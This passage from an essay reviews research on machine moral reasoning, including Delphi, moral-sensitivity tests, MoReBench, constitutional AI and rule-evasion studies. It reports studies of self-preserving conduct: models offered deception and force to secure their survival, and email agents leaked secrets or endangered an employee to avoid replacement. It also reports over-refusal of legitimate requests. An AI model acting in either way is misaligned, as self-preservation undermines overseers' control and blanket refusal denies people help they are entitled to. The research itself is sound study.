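They then tried two repairs. First, they collected new judgments on 78,131 queries from Delphi's public website, many of them about race and gender, and added these to the training data for a new version. Its error rate on human rights fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, they combined Delphi with rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The combined system gathers Delphi's verdicts on an action, its parts and several paraphrases, adds the verdicts of the rules, and looks for the largest set of verdicts that do not contradict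 each other. It raised accuracy by 3.7% on difficult, morally charged cases and lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

Jiang and colleagues built the clearest bottom-up system, but they believe that machine morality will need stated constraints as well as judgment learned from examples, and they cite *Moral Machines* in support.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, argue that Delphi predicts moral opinions without reasoning about them. They point out that a program that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics questions would repeat common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. They also cite Albrecht and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that models could beat people on ethics datasets and still change their verdicts when someone reworded a question without changing its moral content.

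The Delphi team describes the Norm Bank as a record of what particular people thought, which the team does not necessarily endorse. They never claimed that their system found moral truth, and they say it is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They reply to those who think moral disagreement makes the project hopeless by citing research in law, anthropology, psychology and philosophy that has found a good deal of agreement between societies. These replies are fair, but they don't answer Kilov and colleagues' objection, because a one-line verdict includes no reasons for anyone to examine.

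### Comparing models with people

Later models do give reasons, and Kilov and colleagues designed a test to grade those reasons. They gave 12 short moral stories from published research to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and to 22 people who were not philosophers. Each respondent had to list the morally relevant features of the story, weigh them, explain why each one mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Another 590 people compared the answers in pairs, without being told which came from a machine.

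The researchers analysed the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models use. Four of the six models beat people at identifying the relevant features. GPT-4o did best, with a coefficient of 0.33, which means assessors would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks.

The humans had an advantage in this contest. Four to six people answered each story, and the researchers entered only the best of their answers, but used each model's first answer.

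In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 stories that no model could have seen in training. They removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models now did worse than people at finding those features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest coefficient, −0.35, which means assessors would prefer its answer to a person's about 41% of the time. The figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model would be about 45% and 47%. GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly from people.

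Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", which is strong language for differences of this size. They can't attribute the whole change to buried details, because the second experiment used different stories and assessors. Most assessors in the first experiment lived in North America, and most in the second lived in Britain. Still, the result shows that success on tidy published stories may not carry over to messier ones.

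The second experiment included answers from professional moral philosophers, and assessors rated them no higher than other people's. Perhaps everyday dilemmas don't call for professional training, or perhaps lay assessors fail to recognise its benefits. The same doubt about assessors applies to ratings of moral advice. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2025 study in which Dillion and colleagues found that a language model could rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. People's impressions are relevant to whose advice they will trust, but they are a weaker measure of moral skill because length and style can sway them, as Lazar says of his own lab's assessors.

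### A thousand cases with distractions

Lazar's lab tested buried details again on a much larger scale, using a method that needed no human assessors. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a model that understands a situation should find the same moral features in it when irrelevant material is added. They had GPT-5.4 write stories about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, set in contexts from personal relationships to society as a whole, and kept 1,000 of them. They then added an unrelated emotional anecdote, irrelevant details within the story, or someone else's earlier conversation with a chatbot.

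Eight models listed the morally relevant features of each story with and without the distractions. The researchers used embeddings to match each feature to the most similar one in the other list, then averaged the similarities. They also compared each model's lists for two unrelated stories, which gave a floor of 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. Lists for the clean and distracted versions of the same story had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, well above the floor for every model. A very small model from 2024 scored close to the floor or below it in several conditions, so the measure could detect failure.

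The distractions often changed how many features a model listed. Kilov and colleagues think this mostly reflects how finely the model divided up the same moral content, though they acknowledge that their measure could miss real changes. For example, suppose a model keeps four of five features nearly intact, with a similarity of 0.9 each, and replaces the fifth with something unrelated that scores 0.6. The average is still 0.84, a typical score in this study, even if the lost feature should have decided the case.

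The new stories were also easier in one respect. Each needed a high share of words linked to morality in a dictionary of moral language, and the researchers preferred the stories that scored highest. In the 2025 paper, the lab had argued that readers can see at once what is at stake from words such as "steal" and "save", and it had removed such language from its harder stories. The larger test therefore shows that models can ignore added clutter, but not that they can notice a moral problem described without moral language.

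A model's list can also stay the same without being good. Kilov and colleagues point out that a model would pass if it gave the same generic answer to every distracted version. Their study has no human baseline, and they rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on clean cases. The study also covers only the features that models list. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* that distractions of the same kind can still change a model's verdict.

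### Marking models against experts' criteria

In *MoReBench*, Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the quality of moral reasoning more directly. They assembled 1,000 dilemmas, a little over half about advising a person and the rest about an AI system acting on its own. For each dilemma, an expert in moral philosophy wrote a rubric listing at least 20 things a good answer should include or avoid, and a second expert reviewed it. The 53 experts produced 23,018 criteria in all.

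Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3. Suppose a rubric for a medical dilemma had only three criteria: noticing that the patient has not consented (3), considering the family's wishes (2), and recommending something illegal (−3). An answer that noticed the lack of consent but didn't consider the family's wishes would get 3 points, plus 3 more for not recommending anything illegal. That is 6 of the 8 available points, or 75%. Another language model marks the answers. According to Lazar, the best models scored about 60% to 70%.

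Chiu and colleagues concluded that leading models were still weak at moral reasoning, and that neither a model's size nor its results in mathematics, coding and science predicted how well it would do. They also found that models favoured certain ethical theories, including Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics of duty. No one had coded these theories into the models, but they may have picked up the preference as a side effect of training.

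A score of 65% is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would get. Chiu and colleagues had experts write good answers of about 500 words to 30 of the dilemmas. Answers reaching one conclusion averaged 0.53 and those reaching the opposite conclusion averaged 0.55, where 1 is perfect. The paper's formula gives scores from −1 to 1, but its text describes a scale of 0 to 100, so these averages may not be comparable with the models' percentages. They do show that careful experts also leave many criteria unmet.

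Zhu and Lazar saw a different problem. The experts had written rubrics, while the models had written essays, and no essay can cover every consideration that a rubric lists. So they gave models the experts' task and checked how much of each expert rubric appeared in the model's rubric for the same case. On a sample of 100 cases, every model did much better this way:

| Model | Score for the model's essay | Expert rubric content in the model's rubric |
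|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 86.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.4% | 81.2% |

Zhu and Lazar take the small models' results as a sign that moral knowledge is widespread among language models, which fits the view that models learn it from text. But the same results make the 89% figure less impressive. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered more of the experts' content than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, which suggests that a long list of standard considerations is enough for a high score. The essays, which require a model to select and organise those considerations, separate strong models from weak ones much better.

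Models also listed considerations that the experts had left out. Across 11 models and 100 cases, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only a model had made and 2,542 that only an expert had. They used GPT-5.4 to help decide which points were unique, and GPT-5.4's own rubrics came out furthest ahead of the experts', so its judgements may have been biased towards its own wording. A longer list also isn't necessarily better, since a philosopher may leave out a consideration because it hardly matters.

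Their last argument is that 44% of the experts' rubrics broke MoReBench's own requirement of generality. When they rewrote these rubrics to comply, the models' essay scores rose by 18.4 points on average. Lazar describes the rewriting as removing ambiguities. The rubrics therefore probably caused some of the original shortfall, although the new criteria, if they are broader, are also easier to satisfy. The reply shows that the 60% to 70% figure understates what the models know, but it gives weaker evidence that the models can weigh what they know as well as an expert.

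### What the evidence supports

Together, these studies make a strong case that language models have learned to judge situations described to them. The models find most of the considerations that experts find and respond sensibly when the facts change, and people often like their answers at least as much as other people's. Wallach had expected framing a situation to be one of the hardest parts, and models now do much of it well, at least in text.

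But a description leaves out most of what a person would see and hear. Lazar says that anyone who has reduced a real situation to fewer than 500 words has already done almost all the work of moral sensitivity. Tests with images are less encouraging so far. Rezaei and colleagues used scenes filmed from a first-person viewpoint in their 2025 test EgoNormia, and found that models were far worse than people at recognising which norms applied. Lazar's lab thought many of the multiple-choice questions were ambiguous and labelled 190 video clips for a test of its own. He says the lab's test does not yet support definite conclusions about what models can do with video.

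How much credit the models deserve also depends on what counts as moral competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that current models lack it if the term requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others. By the behavioural standard that the 2000s authors set, good judgment is real progress.

But matching people's verdicts doesn't show how a model reached its own. It may be imitating the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports that Haas and colleagues call this possibility the facsimile problem. The scores also don't distinguish between the kinds of learning that machine ethicists proposed. Delphi learned from people's verdicts and never acted on its own, so its success is evidence for learning from cases that people have judged, but not for learning by trial and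 reward.

Delphi is also the only system in these studies whose moral training is known to have consisted almost entirely of human examples. Anthropic and OpenAI, which made several of the highest-scoring models, also use written principles to shape their models' behaviour, so their models' scores are not evidence that examples alone would have been enough.

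## The case that learning succeeded only together with written principles

If written principles help explain why language models behave as well as they do, the models confirm the hybrid approach that Allen, Smit and Wallach favoured, not the bottom-up one. Whether this is so depends partly on what they meant by a hybrid and what the principles do during training.

### What a hybrid was supposed to be

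In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* (2010), Wallach, Franklin and Allen expected that people would eventually need systems that keep the flexibility of bottom-up learning but evaluate their choices by top-down principles. They added that the designer of such a hybrid must specify how the learning and the principles interact. Their proposal used LIDA, a model of human cognition that Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis was turning into software.

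A LIDA agent repeats a cycle of sensing, attending and acting. In each cycle it builds a model of its situation, and parts of that model compete for attention. It broadcasts the winning part to the rest of the system, which selects an action. The bottom-up part of its morality consists of positive and negative feelings of various strengths, which its memory links to people, objects and actions. These links grow stronger when they come to attention. The agent makes most of its moral choices this way, within one cycle and without deliberating.

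Stated rules matter when a situation is new enough to need thought. Wallach and colleagues give the example of an employee who wants to copy the office's Photoshop software onto a home computer. A small process called a proposer brings the idea to attention, and a timer starts. Copying is associated with stealing, so the idea retrieves the rule against stealing from memory, and a process called an objector uses the rule to stop the timer. A supporter might restart it on the grounds that most of the work would benefit the company. The agent acts on a proposal when the timer runs out with no further objection. The argument cannot go on forever, because the timer runs for a little less time after each restart and every proposer, objector or supporter weakens each time it gets attention.

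In this design a rule cannot veto an action, because a strong proposal eventually outlasts a weak objection, and a deadline can force a choice before the agent has dealt with every objection. A rule can also become a habit. If the agent often applies the rule against stealing to software, it forms a category for unlicensed copying and links that category to negative feelings. After enough repetition, no proposer suggests copying.

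LIDA was a design, so it didn't test whether hybrids work. Franklin's group had built only parts of it and had postponed the problem of language. Wallach and colleagues called the model morally neutral because it could act on strong impulses without considering anyone else's needs.

Allen described a looser role for principles a year later. In the online discussion of his essay *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), the philosopher Jonathan Dancy objected that a machine need not follow moral principles if it responds appropriately to each situation. Allen replied that ethical theories may mainly identify dimensions, such as welfare or respect, on which people can evaluate an action afterwards, and that the principles need not be active reasons when an agent decides. He regarded them as rules of thumb and thought that no higher principle could settle conflicts between them.

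### What Allen and Wallach have said since

In a spring 2022 Carnegie Council podcast with Wallach, Allen complained that Delphi's makers had not considered a hybrid, and he thought its mistakes were foreseeable. Early users had found, for example, that it condemned someone who mashed potatoes "violently" to feed their children. The Delphi team's later account, which includes a version with Gert's rules, partly addresses his complaint.

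Allen also said that the need for a hybrid had been on the agenda for more than 20 years, and that neither approach could work alone. He and his co-authors had put this less firmly in 2011, although they had already written in a 2010 paper that hybrids would be needed.

By 2022 Wallach and Allen had become more interested in how people and machines work together than in building moral machines. They credited this partly to Deborah Johnson, who had asked them why they focused on autonomy when people usually set the machines' roles. Allen said machines "remain fundamentally dumb" and that people do the adapting. He still believed moral machines were possible in principle, while Wallach doubted that computers could acquire some of the higher capacities that refined moral decisions require. ChatGPT came out later that year, so neither was judging the assistants people use now.

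### Constitutional AI step by step

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI in 2022. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) describes its aim as giving models explicit values that people can read and inspect, instead of values that come implicitly from a large amount of human feedback. Suppose a user asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing. Training on this request would go roughly as follows:

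1. **Draft.** A model that has been tuned only to be helpful explains how to install spyware on her phone.
2. **Critique.** The developer's software shows the model its draft with one principle from the constitution and asks how the draft falls short. The model writes that secret surveillance invades the girlfriend's privacy and may be illegal.
3. **Revision.** The model rewrites the answer. It now declines to help with spying and suggests that he talk to her about what is worrying him. It can repeat the critique and revision with other principles.
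4. **Training on revisions.** The developer trains a model to give the revised answers to the original requests. These examples leave out the principles and the critiques.
5. **Preferences.** The newly trained model writes pairs of answers to many requests. Another model reads each pair with a principle and chooses the better answer.
6. **Reinforcement learning.** The developer trains a reward model on those choices and then proceeds as in ordinary preference tuning.

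*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains how the last two steps turn a principle into a number. In the experiments, the model that compares answers is a pretrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt. The researchers label the two answers A and B and record the probability the model gives to each letter. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.15, they rescale these to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they add up to 1. The reward model then learns to predict an 80% preference for A, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.4 in the Bradley–Terry formula.

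For comparisons about harm, Anthropic's original method limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because the resulting models behaved better. With that limit, the 80% preference would become 60% and the reward gap would shrink to about 0.4. Each application of a principle therefore changes the model only slightly, and its behaviour reflects a very large number of these small changes.

People's judgments also remain part of the process. When Kundu and colleagues reproduced the standard method, they trained the reward model on 97,706 human comparisons about helpfulness and the same number of machine comparisons about harm, so it was almost literally a hybrid.

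### Later uses of written principles

OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how the company's models should behave, including whose instructions take priority when a user and a developer disagree. In deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI introduced the same year, OpenAI gives a model the relevant written policies, and the model produces answers along with reasoning that refers to them. OpenAI then removes the policies from the prompt and trains a model on the reasoning and answers, so it learns to recall the policies on its own. Finally, OpenAI applies reinforcement learning with a grader that has access to the policies.

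Deliberative alignment resembles LIDA, the 2010 architecture, more closely than constitutional AI does. In LIDA, a proposal prompts the agent to recall a rule before it acts. A model trained by deliberative alignment can likewise recall a policy while reasoning about a request. Constitutional AI mainly uses principles to evaluate answers a model has already written, which is closer to what Allen described to Dancy.

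Anthropic's current constitution for Claude is long and gives reasons for much of its guidance. It contains a few absolute prohibitions but relies mostly on judgment. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) see this preference for judgment over clear rules as one difference between Anthropic's document and OpenAI's.

Researchers outside these companies can use similar methods on models that anyone can download. *Open Character Training* (2025) describes a procedure for giving an assistant one of 11 personas. The researchers write a constitution for the persona by hand and generate pairs of answers for preference tuning. Finally, they train the model to imitate generated text in which it reflects on its own character. The small models they used, from Meta, Alibaba and Google, had already been through post-training, so the constitutions refined existing assistants rather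 than creating them from base models.

The principles in such documents can conflict, as Asimov's laws did. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between values in such documents. They found thousands of cases where the document contradicted itself or was open to more than one interpretation. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also ranked the competing values differently. When a document doesn't settle a question, the model's answer must depend on something else it has learned.

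### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu and colleagues tested how detailed a constitution needs to be. Models trained on human feedback could be helpful and still say troubling things. One listed secrecy, deception and force when asked about protecting something essential to its survival. The researchers wrote four principles against each of five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation. They compared these 20 principles with a constitution whose only principle was to do what was best for humanity.

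This general constitution had nine wordings, though people often describe it as a single principle. The criterion in one wording is which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer, and in another it is which response is less risky for humanity in the long run. The researchers picked one wording at random for each comparison.

On multiple-choice questions about the five traits and closely related ones, the reward model trained with the general constitution did almost as well as the one trained with specific principles. It did worst on insistence on a personal identity, choosing the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less obviously connected to the good of humanity. The general constitution appeared to work on these traits only in the largest model, which had 175 billion parameters.

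Although the researchers had not trained the largest model on ordinary harmful text, it also recognised such text better than a reward model of the same size trained on human comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. But when they trained an assistant with the general constitution and no human comparisons about helpfulness, it grew evasive after about 250 training steps, answering difficult questions by telling people to consult human experts. Adding the human comparisons prevented this.

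An instruction to do what is best for humanity sounds like utilitarianism, which Allen and colleagues thought no machine could compute. Kundu and colleagues avoided the computation because their model used what it had learned from text to guess which answer a humane person would prefer. They saw this reliance on text as a potentially huge problem, because the model's idea of the good of humanity depends on its pretraining data and will vary with language, culture and period. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias may be hard to detect before release.

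Specific principles gave Kundu and colleagues finer control over particular harms, but a longer list isn't always necessary. *C3AI* (2025) used a statistical method to select 15 of Anthropic's 58 principles and trained a model on those alone.

Li and colleagues tested whether it helps to explain the principles. They wrote three documents with the same five core rules. The first contained only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third divided them into many subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer documents improved the models' behaviour in new situations, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, a model from Alibaba, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In the newer Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%.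 Kundu and colleagues had asked how general a principle should be, and these results suggest that the reasons given for it also matter.

### The bottom-up reply

A defender of bottom-up learning can accept all this and still deny that language models are hybrids. The rule base of a 2000s moral machine would have controlled its decisions directly. A constitution is prose, and it has no effect until a model that already understands words such as "harm" and "privacy" interprets it. Training then turns those interpretations into dispositions, and the finished model can act on them without consulting the document.

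The 2010 paper by Wallach and colleagues gives this reply some support. They wrote that a bottom-up approach may use a prior theory to specify the system's task, as long as the theory does not specify how the system works or what controls it. A constitution used only to choose training examples arguably fits this description. Kundu and colleagues also found that the same nine wordings had much less effect on the smaller models, which shows how much the written principles rely on learning.

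But the hybrid's proponents never required rules to control everything. In LIDA, other considerations could override rules, and rules could become habits. Allen thought principles might serve mainly to evaluate actions afterwards. During training, Constitutional AI turns principles into habits and uses them to evaluate responses the model has already written. By the definitions of 2010, it is at least as much a hybrid as a bottom-up system, so the definitions alone can't settle the dispute.

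A more useful question is whether models would behave equally well if developers had never written the principles.

### Experiments that could separate the two readings

A clean experiment would train some copies of a base model only on examples of good behaviour, chosen by people who had no written principles to guide them, and train other copies on the principles as well. Researchers would then test all the copies in situations that neither the examples nor the principles covered. If both groups behaved equally well, the principles would be only a convenience for developers. Even this experiment would not exclude written principles entirely, because the human writing used in pretraining is full of commandments, codes of conduct and moral philosophy.

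Kundu and colleagues found that a reward model trained with a general constitution recognised harm better than one trained on human comparisons. This suggests that a model can learn something from stated principles that it doesn't reliably learn from people's choices. But the two models also learned from different questions and answers, so the principles may not explain the whole difference.

Li and colleagues ran a more direct test. They added a stage between pretraining and post-training that trains a model on many generated documents about its written principles. A deliberately simple experiment used chats in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a concern for affordability, and another to an attachment to American culture. The researchers trained one copy of a small Llama base model on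 each set, then trained both copies on the same chats.

The copies drew different lessons from the same examples. The one that had read about affordability preferred cheaper things in areas such as art and transport, and the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. A bottom-up account based on the examples alone cannot explain this difference. But both copies learned the principles by predicting text, just as a base model learns everything else. The experiment therefore shows that stating a principle can change what a model learns, but not that the principle has to control the model from outside.

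They then tried the method on a more serious problem. The models worked as email agents for a company, found out that they might be replaced, and had a chance to prevent it by leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The documents explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The examples were ordinary conversations in line with the same principles, with no email agents in them. The models took harmful actions at these rates:

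| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents and examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents alone also did much worse than the combination. This is good evidence for the hybrid reading, but it weakens as the number of examples grows. With up to 80,000 examples that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B reached a rate near zero without the documents. For that model, the documents mostly reduced the amount of training data needed, since the combination matched that result with about a tenth as many examples with reasoning.

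Li and colleagues had the examples written to match the document, and they based the version with reasoning on the first stage of deliberative alignment. Even the model that learned "only from examples" was therefore learning from applications of the written principles. They did not test what a model would learn from people who were simply behaving well.

### Refusing to help people around unjust rules

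If models are successful hybrids, their learned judgment should help them recognise when a rule has an exception. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested this in *Blind Refusal* with requests for help getting around rules. Some of the rules were just and properly applied, and a good model should decline to help people evade those. The others came from an authority with no right to impose them, were unjust or absurd, were applied unfairly, or allowed an exception in the user's situation. One user was a journalist under authoritarian censorship.

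Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the 1,290 cases, which covered 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords. Automated checks removed those whose injustice would not be immediately obvious to a politically moderate person. The researchers collected answers from 18 configurations of models in seven families, and GPT-5.4 classified each answer without being told which model wrote it. Its classifications of whether a model had helped agreed closely with those of two human reviewers.

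The models declined to help in 75.4% of the cases where the rule did not deserve compliance. This figure includes answers that offered sympathy or legal alternatives but not what the user had asked for. The models helped in the remaining 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the cases where the rule was sound. Some caution was reasonable, since over half of the requests about bad rules required potentially dangerous knowledge, such as how to defeat a security system. But the models still declined 59.6% of the requests about bad rules that required no such knowledge.

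Pattison and colleagues found that models were about six times as likely to help someone break a bad rule as a sound one. In cases that didn't involve dangerous knowledge, the gap was 33 percentage points. Their conclusion that models treat all rule-breaking as equivalent is therefore too strong. The models did take account of whether a rule was just, but usually not enough to change their answer.

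Many of the models also seemed to recognise the problem and refuse anyway. GPT-5.4 judged that they had considered whether the rule deserved compliance in 57.5% of the cases with bad rules, and in 56.5% of the refusals among them. The human reviewers thought GPT-5.4 reached this judgment too often, so the true figures are probably lower. Wallach and colleagues said a hybrid's designer must specify how its learned and stated parts interact. If these models are hybrids, they seem to work like a LIDA agent in which the objector nearly always wins, even after a supporter has made a good case.

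Pattison and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, but this is their interpretation, since they tested no model that had only been pretrained. They call some configurations "base", but this appears to mean only that reasoning was switched off. That made little difference for GPT-5.4, which helped 9.9% of the time without reasoning and 9.7% with it. They also did not trace any refusal to a particular written principle, and a model might instead have learned its caution from labelers' preferences or from examples of refusals.

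Models from different developers varied widely. The GPT-5.4 models helped with 7.7% to 10.8% of the requests about bad rules, while xAI's Grok-4 helped with 58.0%. Grok-4 also helped with 33.5% of the requests to evade sound rules, so it was more permissive but not much better at telling the two apart. Pattison and colleagues thought Gemini and Claude did best, though neither helped often against bad rules while rarely helping against sound ones. OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models with detailed written principles, so such principles alone do not determine how a model treats an unjust rule.

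A model also has only the user's account of a rule and usually can't check it. Someone who wants to evade a fair rule can describe it as unfair, and a developer may reasonably accept some unhelpful refusals to avoid helping that person. This could justify some of the refusals, but it is a weaker reason when the rule would be absurd on anyone's account.

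## The case that text cannot replace moral experience

If the 2000s prediction was about agents that learn by living among others and dealing with the results of their own actions, language models are not a test of it, however good their answers are.

Machine ethicists had reasons to think such experience might matter. They suspected that moral judgment depends on capacities that reasoning alone does not supply.

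### The supra-rational faculties

In 2007 Wallach called these capacities supra-rational faculties. The main ones were emotional intelligence, social skill and embodiment, which means having a body in the same environment as other people and animals. He thought these might be the basis for higher faculties, including consciousness, a grasp of meaning, and theory of mind, the recognition that others have beliefs and wants of their own.

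Wallach gave two reasons why morality might need them. First, researchers such as the neurologist Antonio Damasio had come to see emotion as helpful, and perhaps essential, in making decisions, although the Stoic ideal of moral reasoning without passion had lasted until recently. Second, Wallach thought that the right action in a social situation is often not settled in advance, and that people work it out as they respond to one another. For example, how frankly a nurse should speak to a frightened patient may depend on how the patient takes the first sentence.

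Robotics offered a way to build such faculties from the bottom up. Rodney Brooks of MIT advocated robots that responded to sensor input with simple behaviours, without first building an internal picture of their surroundings. Researchers who had studied with him were trying to add social skills and a theory of mind, one small task at a time. Wallach wrote that the hard work of combining these skills was still to come.

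In the same paper, however, Wallach suggested that a computer free of the emotions and selfish drives that social codes commonly restrain in people might be capable of perfect moral reasoning. He left open whether machines would need emotions of their own or only the ability to recognise them in people. A language model can recognise jealousy in a letter, whether or not it has ever had an emotion.

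### From facts to an "ought"

Robert Boyles, a philosopher at De La Salle University in Manila, doubts that any bottom-up machine can make real moral judgments. Boyles (2024), in *Can't Bottom-up Artificial Moral Agents Make Moral Judgements?*, bases his argument on a problem that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century:

1. A bottom-up machine gets its understanding of morality only by collecting facts from its environment.
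2. No conclusion about what ought to happen follows from facts alone.
3. Therefore the machine's moral judgments have no proper basis, even when they sound right.

Suppose a machine watches 100 shoppers receive too much change, and 95 of them give it back. The machine can infer that the next shopper will probably give it back too, but not that she ought to. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as "people ought to do what most people do", which the machine has not observed.

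Boyles extends the argument to plans for machines that combine a whole society's values. Someone must decide whose values count and how to measure and combine them. Boyles thinks a machine that has collected only facts has no grounds for deciding, for instance, whether to include children or animals.

One reply is that a language model's training data is full of statements about what people ought to do. People write "you should give it back", and also praise, complain, apologise and describe their shame. The first premise therefore fits a robot that watches shoppers much better than it fits a model trained on what people write.

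Boyles could answer that a sentence in the training data adds only the fact that somebody wrote it. A norm can be popular but wrong. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) gives the example that a model trained on texts from before the American Civil War might condemn Huckleberry Finn for helping Jim escape from slavery.

This answer is right about justification, but it treats training as an inference. Hume's problem is about whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Training may dispose a model to reason from the principle that people ought to keep their promises, much as an upbringing does for a child. Given that principle and the fact that Ann made a promise, the model can validly conclude that she ought to keep it. Whether the principle is correct is a separate question, which people who learned it from their parents also face. Boyles himself likens bottom-up learning to the socialisation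 of children, so if his argument worked, it would seem to undermine children's moral judgments too.

The argument also doesn't favour experience over text, since a robot that lived among people would still be collecting facts about them. Boyles used the same objection against top-down machines in 2022, though he claims only that there are good reasons to suspect a problem, and he leaves hybrid machines for later research. An objection that applies equally to coded and learned morality can't show that a machine needs to learn from life instead of from books.

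### Bodies and feelings

Amy Michelle DeBaets, then at the Kansas City University of Medicine and Biosciences, asked what a machine would need in order to be a moral agent, and not just to make moral judgments. DeBaets (2014), in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, was writing before modern language models, but her account supports an argument against them:

1. A moral agent pursues the good on purpose, through decisions that affect the physical world.
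2. To do so, it needs a body, the ability to learn from the consequences of its decisions, empathy, and a built-in aim of doing good.
3. A system that only produces text has no body and does not learn from what its answers lead to.
4. Therefore it is not a moral agent, whatever it says about right and wrong.

She does not require the body to look human, and the machine can decide in one place and act in another, or in several places at once. But the machine must have a real physical effect, because "morality cannot solely be virtual if it is to be real". A chatbot that only discusses a hospital appointment would fail this requirement, while an agent that cancels the appointment by email might meet it, because a patient then goes without treatment.

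The requirement to learn is harder for language models to meet. DeBaets wants a moral agent to change how it makes decisions after seeing the results of its earlier ones. A model can respond to feedback within a conversation, but its parameters normally stay fixed during use. If a user follows its advice and loses a friend, the model learns nothing lasting unless the developer includes the case in later training.

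DeBaets uses "empathy" to mean a rudimentary theory of mind and the ability to detect when someone needs help, perhaps through sensors that pick up body language, signs of stress and tone of voice. A robot rushing to help should be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack. She doesn't require machines to be conscious, and she thinks machines with all four features are probably possible. Her argument is therefore a reason to doubt that a chatbot is a full moral agent, but not to think that good moral judgment requires feelings.

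Sentimentalism, the view that moral judgment rests on emotion, might give a reason to think that text cannot replace moral experience. Hume traced moral distinctions to feeling. Lazar asks whether a morally competent machine without feelings would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, or whether the view would gain support if models' moral judgments turned out to involve circuits that work like emotions.

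The method Chen and colleagues used to find persona vectors can help answer part of this question. To study fear this way, researchers would compare a model's internal activity on text about frightened people with its activity on text about calm people, find the direction that separates the two, and add it to the model's activity while the model decides what to do. If the model's choices changed, its representation of fear would be affecting its behaviour.

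Such a result would not show that the model felt afraid. A network that predicts stories has to represent its characters' fear, and that representation could influence the model's own answers without any feeling. The experiment could support the idea that moral judgment needs something that functions like an emotion, but it would not answer sentimentalists who think the feeling itself is essential.

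### Right answers for the wrong reasons

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in Nature, Haas, Bridgers and colleagues describe the facsimile problem, which is that a model may only be imitating moral reasoning. They take moral competence to mean giving appropriate answers because of the considerations that make them appropriate. They argue that current tests can't distinguish this from imitation, so good scores don't establish competence.

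Joshua May, a co-author and philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explained the argument to the university's news service, UAB Reporter (2026). Language models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard dilemmas and what experts have written about them. Psychologists designed those dilemmas to reveal human biases, so the dilemmas may not reveal how models go wrong.

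The paper proposes several kinds of test:

- **New cases.** Testers should write cases that models have not seen, and design them to defeat guesses about what the tester wants to hear. One example involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. A model that reacted only to familiar phrases about incest might misjudge it.
- **New wording and formats.** Models have sometimes given opposite answers to the same question when it was multiple-choice and when it asked for a brief reply. Testers should therefore repeat each case in several forms.
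- **Relevant and irrelevant changes.** Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its judgment for the party and keep it for the day of the week.
- **Different cultures.** Some norms vary between societies, so the authors suggest a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures.

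Researchers have carried out parts of this plan. The Delphi team tested whether relevant context changed its model's verdicts, and Lazar's lab added irrelevant details to new stories. Models did fairly well on both tests. These results make pure memorisation less likely, though the models could still have learned shortcuts that happen to work on those cases.

May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be. The argument is about what the evidence can establish, and it doesn't imply any limit on what a machine can learn from text. A model trained only on text could pass all of these tests, even if a robot with years of social experience failed them.

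Matthew Brophy thinks that developers and regulators don't need to know whether a model really understands morality. He assumes that it doesn't, and proposes ten criteria for judging what it does:

| Criterion | What the system should do |
|---|---|
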